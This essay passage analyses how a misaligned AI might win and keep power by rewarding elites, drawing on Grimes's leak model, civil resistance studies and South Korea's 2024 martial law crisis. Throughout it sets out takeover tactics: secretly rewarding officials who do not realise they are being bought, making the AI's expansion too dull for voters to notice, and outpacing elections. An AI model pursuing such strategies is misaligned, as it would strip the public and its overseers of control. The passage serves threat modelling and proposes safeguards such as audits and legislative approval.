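Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of how long a group can keep a secret, to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. The chance that someone has exposed the secret after t years is:

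L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that any one of them reveals it in a given year, on purpose or by accident.

Grimes estimated p from three American secrets that became public. The lowest estimate, about 4 in a million, comes from the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. The Tuskegee experiment, in which health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives almost the same rate. The highest, 245 in a million, comes from the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. The table applies the formula over five years.

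| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest leak rate | Chance of exposure at the highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 81% | 99% |

An AI could openly buy ten veto players with little risk of exposure at either leak rate, but if it openly bought a whole army, the arrangement would almost certainly leak. With 1,000 people, whether the arrangement stays secret depends on the leak rate, which is the weakest part of the model.

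Grimes chose figures that favour the conspirators. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the NSA's staff, though far fewer would have known about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, each was about 30 times more likely to leak than he estimated. The chance of exposure for 1,000 people over five years would then be 44 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

The choice of cases, by contrast, pushes the estimated leak rate up, because all three secrets came out and nobody can count the ones that people kept. *Do conspiracies tend to fail?* makes this objection to the general belief that conspiracies fail, and calls Grimes's study seriously flawed. Grimes admits that exposed cases may exaggerate the leak rate, but thinks his generous headcounts more than offset this.

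The formula also allows for at most one expected leak a year, so even if a billion people knew a secret, the chance of exposure within a year would be only 63 per cent. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) explains that the formula works only if the number of people who know stays constant. The original paper had wrongly suggested that the total risk could fall as conspirators died. An AI could not make itself much safer by getting rid of its allies quickly, since Grimes expects this would cause panic and make the others more likely to talk.

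In Grimes's model, a single leak is enough to end a conspiracy, but two of his own cases suggest otherwise. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked for the FBI, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about its forensic tests between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee experiment in the mid-1960s, but Peter Buxtun didn't expose it until 1972.

### Recipients with nothing to reveal

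The model is least useful when the people who benefit don't know that the benefits are meant to secure their acquiescence. Grimes's N includes only people who know about the deception. In AI 2027, a senator who consults Agent-5 for hours every day thinks she has an excellent assistant, so she has no secret to tell. If the other recipients also don't know, N is zero however many of them there are, and the AI can reward thousands of people without any extra risk of a leak.

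The model leaves out the possibility that an outsider could discover the arrangement. Each official sees only the advice he receives, but an auditor who compared the advice given to many officials might notice that those who had voted to expand the AI's role got better answers. The officials would probably hand over their records, because they would see no reason to hide them. Montesinos's clients in Peru, by contrast, knew that the evidence could send them to prison.

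### What exposure changes

Exposure can show an official who already suspected the AI that his colleagues now suspect it too. This matters because people act on what they expect others to do, as Singh argues about coups. Exposure can also turn a reward that was safe to accept into evidence in a trial.

Exposure doesn't stop the AI unless somebody acts on it. The leaked Montesinos video brought down a government because a television channel, rival politicians and prosecutors could still use it. In AI 2027, the leaked memo leads only to a committee, which votes to keep the AI running. The evidence also differs, since anyone can understand a film of a man handing over cash, while experts may disagree for months about whether a model is misaligned.

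If elites then do nothing, the AI's opponents have to rely on the public.

### Mass campaigns and security forces that change sides

The best-known evidence on what an angry public can achieve comes from Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or secede. According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones.

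Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mainly by the number of people who take part. More people will join a peaceful campaign because it involves less physical danger and less moral compromise. A large and varied crowd can disrupt the economy and is more likely to win over some of the regime's own supporters, including soldiers. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a set of notes on their book, Levine reports that members of the security forces defected in 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns. Defections may be partly a result of success as well as a cause, because soldiers have good reason to leave a government they expect to fall.

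Levine also notes that rulers often refuse to give up power because they fear for their lives, and that a campaign that has stayed peaceful can more credibly promise to spare them. Officials who had accepted an AI's rewards might have the same fear. Some would probably give up the arrangement sooner if they trusted its opponents not to ruin them.

Later work has weakened the comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reran the book's eight main regressions and got the same estimates. But in three of them, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant by itself. The book had marked those three results as highly significant because nonviolence and the number of participants were jointly significant.

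Dworschak also argues that the data probably omit many peaceful campaigns that failed, because foreign journalists and historians pay more attention to wars and to revolutions that succeed. Another researcher found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that the researcher may have used different criteria for inclusion. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn the book's main finding.

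Crabtree and Holbein (2026) conclude in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* that the international data give no clear basis for thinking peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective. They add that this is not evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth's website now includes an erratum and corrected tables, both updated in April 2026.

For an AI that relies on a few rewarded elites, whether crowds can win at all matters more than whether they do better than guerrillas. Failed campaigns missing from the data affect that question too. If two went unrecorded for every ten campaigns in the data, the crowds' success rate would drop from 53 to 44 per cent.

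Chenoweth and Shay, in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, also find that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001. According to the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, about 90 per cent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010. That figure excludes campaigns with other aims, so it isn't directly comparable with the 53 per cent. Still, a small group of rewarded elites has less to fear from a mass campaign today than the twentieth-century figures suggest.

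### Why soldiers who take the money may not shoot

A soldier who accepts a reward for staying in barracks has not agreed to kill anyone. Firing on a crowd is active support, and he could go to prison for it if the government falls.

Suppose a soldier receives benefits worth 5 and will lose them if he refuses an order to shoot into a crowd. He thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the government will fall and a court will punish him for shooting, which would be as bad for him as losing 50. His expected loss is therefore 10 if he shoots and 5 if he refuses, so he takes the benefits until he is ordered to shoot, then refuses. To change his decision, his paymaster would have to offer benefits worth more than 10, and much more if he hated killing people or thought he might recognise someone in the crowd.

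If an AI rewards only generals, they still have to persuade soldiers who received nothing to obey. This is harder when the crowd is peaceful. Chenoweth and Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008) argues that armed campaigns give a government a justification for violence and are less likely than peaceful ones to make its supporters defect.

Soldiers don't always refuse to fire on demonstrators, as the shootings in Iran in January 2026 showed. The foreign militiamen there probably had fewer friends and relatives in the crowds than local conscripts did, and armed robots would have none.

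### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law to try to disable the National Assembly, the parliament, which his opponents controlled. The armed forces proved unreliable. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* classes the attempt as a self-coup, in which a leader already in office uses illegal means to paralyse other parts of the state.

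Yoon first called 11 cabinet members to his office. Several later testified that he had announced his decision instead of asking for their views, according to *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026). At about half past ten, he declared martial law on television. His martial law command then issued a decree that banned political activity, placed the media under its control and allowed arrests without warrants.

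Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), an unofficial translation of the Constitutional Court's later ruling, describes what Yoon ordered. On his instructions, the defence minister sent soldiers to the Assembly, where some arrived by helicopter and broke windows to get in. Yoon called the national police chief six times, and the police blocked the entrances. Not enough legislators had gathered to vote yet, so Yoon ordered the army's special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside". The defence minister also told military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and several party leaders.

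Meanwhile, citizens rushed to the Assembly building to protest. Some legislators climbed over the walls, while others never got in. The troops hesitated and did not clear the chamber. Within a few hours, 190 of the Assembly's 300 members had gathered, and they voted unanimously to end martial law. The cabinet lifted it about six hours after Yoon declared it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Former South Korean president receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports.

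The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court's eight justices unanimously removed him from office in April 2025. A Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. The judges described sending the army to the Assembly as the core of the case, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026). Yoon appealed, prosecutors again asked for the death penalty, and the appeals court has scheduled its verdict for 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

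Courts have also ruled on related charges. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence, partly because Yoon had used presidential security forces to resist arrest weeks after his impeachment. In December 2026 an appeals court reduced another sentence from 30 years to 23. That case concerned drones Yoon had sent into North Korea to create a crisis before martial law, as AFP's *South Korea cuts ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol's jail term for drone flights* (2026) reports.

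People who went along with Yoon also received long sentences. Koo's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* reports that the defence minister got 30 years, the national police chief 12 and Seoul's police chief 10, while the court acquitted two other defendants for lack of evidence. The prime minister, Han Duck-soo, received 15 years. An appeals court shortened the former justice minister's sentence but upheld his conviction, reasoning that a man with his career must have known that martial law was unconstitutional, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026). Such sentences should make officials more reluctant to go along when they understand what is happening, but would do little to deter those who mistake a misaligned AI for a useful tool.

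### Which group was decisive

South Korea's Constitutional Court found that the Assembly could vote so quickly only because the public resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. *South Korea's Impeachment Tests* (Kwak, 2025) credits both groups, along with the legislators who forced their way in, including 19 from Yoon's own party. Daniel Sneider, a Stanford lecturer and former journalist in South Korea, puts civil society first in The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*.

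The motion that night needed 151 votes and would have had 171 even without the 19 from Yoon's party. Impeachment required 200, so it depended on some of his party's members. A first attempt on 7 December failed because almost the entire party stayed away. A week later the Assembly impeached him by 204 votes to 85, with 12 of the 204 coming from his party, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*. Without those 12 votes, he would have stayed in office.

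The soldiers were probably decisive that night, since only they could have emptied the chamber before the vote. But they may have hesitated because of the crowd, and nobody can know what they would have done without it. The soldiers, the crowd and the legislators each made it easier for the others to resist, and the vote gave the soldiers a lawful reason to leave.

The Constitutional Court's ruling describes orders but no rewards, so the case is better evidence about obedience than about loyalty gained through rewards. But it suggests that winning over a defence minister and two police chiefs is not enough if their subordinates are half-hearted.

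### Elected officials and the pace of elections

The main democratic objection to the idea that an AI needs to satisfy only elites is that elected officials get their power from voters, so they can tolerate an AI only while their voters do. Twelve members of Yoon's party, for example, voted to impeach him after a week of protests. Legislators who stood by an unpopular president were clearly risking their seats, though we can't tell from the votes whether that was the twelve members' motive.

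Voters' anger can outweigh the rewards an AI offers a politician. In an invented example, a legislator values her seat at 100 and the AI's favours at 10. If few voters care about AI, helping it might reduce her chance of re-election from 60 to 55 per cent. Her expected loss is 5, which is less than the favours are worth, so she helps. If voters are angry, her chance might fall to 30 per cent, an expected loss of 30, so she refuses. Selective rewards therefore work best on issues that voters ignore, which gives the AI a reason to make its expansion too dull to attract their attention.

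The usual reply is that elections are slow and AI may change things quickly. In AI 2027, people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, eleven months before the next American presidential election. A senator with five years left in her term has even less reason to worry about current public opinion.

Democracies can also act between elections, however, and South Korea did so at very different speeds.

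| Response | Time after the declaration |
|---|---|
| The Assembly votes and martial law ends | About six hours |
| The Assembly impeaches Yoon | 11 days |
| The Constitutional Court removes him | Four months |
| Voters elect his rival, Lee Jae Myung | Six months |
| A court sentences Yoon to life in prison | 443 days |

If an AI needed a year to put itself beyond human control, all but the last of these would be fast enough. But South Koreans all learned of the danger at once, from a televised speech. A phased takeover may never include an event that sends people into the streets, and officials can approve each stage without voters noticing.

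Kwak points out that the Assembly's power to end martial law would be practically useless if the president's own party held a majority and supported him. He wants the constitution to require the consent of two thirds of the Assembly before martial law begins, or within about 72 hours in an emergency such as an invasion. A similar rule could require legislators to approve in advance any transfer of weapons or power stations to an AI. The AI would then need their active support, and voters would have a specific decision to object to.

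### When an AI needs both elites and the public

Selective rewards and general prosperity are complements if each makes the other more useful to the AI, and substitutes if each makes the other less necessary. The table uses invented figures to compare two political systems.

In the democracy, the AI keeps running only if officials accept it and voters tolerate it. Officials accept it 50 per cent of the time without rewards and 90 per cent with them. Discontented voters tolerate it 30 per cent of the time and prosperous voters 90 per cent. In the dictatorship, the AI loses its protection only if people revolt and soldiers refuse to shoot. Discontented people revolt 50 per cent of the time and prosperous people 10 per cent. Soldiers refuse 40 per cent of the time without rewards and 10 per cent with them.

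| System and public | AI survives without selective rewards | AI survives with them | Gain from rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, discontented | 15% | 27% | 12 points |
| Democracy, prosperous | 45% | 81% | 36 points |
| Dictatorship, discontented | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Dictatorship, prosperous | 96% | 99% | 3 points |

In the democracy, rewards are worth three times as much when the public is prosperous, so rewards and public prosperity are complements. In the dictatorship they are substitutes, because an AI with loyal soldiers has little need for the public to be content.

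The two are probably even more complementary in real democracies than the table suggests, because it treats officials and voters as independent, when elected officials also watch what their voters think. Exposure strengthens the link, since voters who learn that an AI has been enriching their representatives are likely to forgive this more easily if they are doing well themselves. AI 2027, where politicians and the public both benefit, fits this pattern.

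Even in a democracy, rewards and prosperity remain complements only while voters, courts or human soldiers can act before the AI's control becomes irreversible. If the AI needs six months to secure that control and nobody can force a vote for a year, it can neglect the public, as in the dictatorship in the table. An AI would have to keep the public content for longest in a country where journalists can publish what they find, legislators must approve each transfer of power in advance and people still serve in the army.
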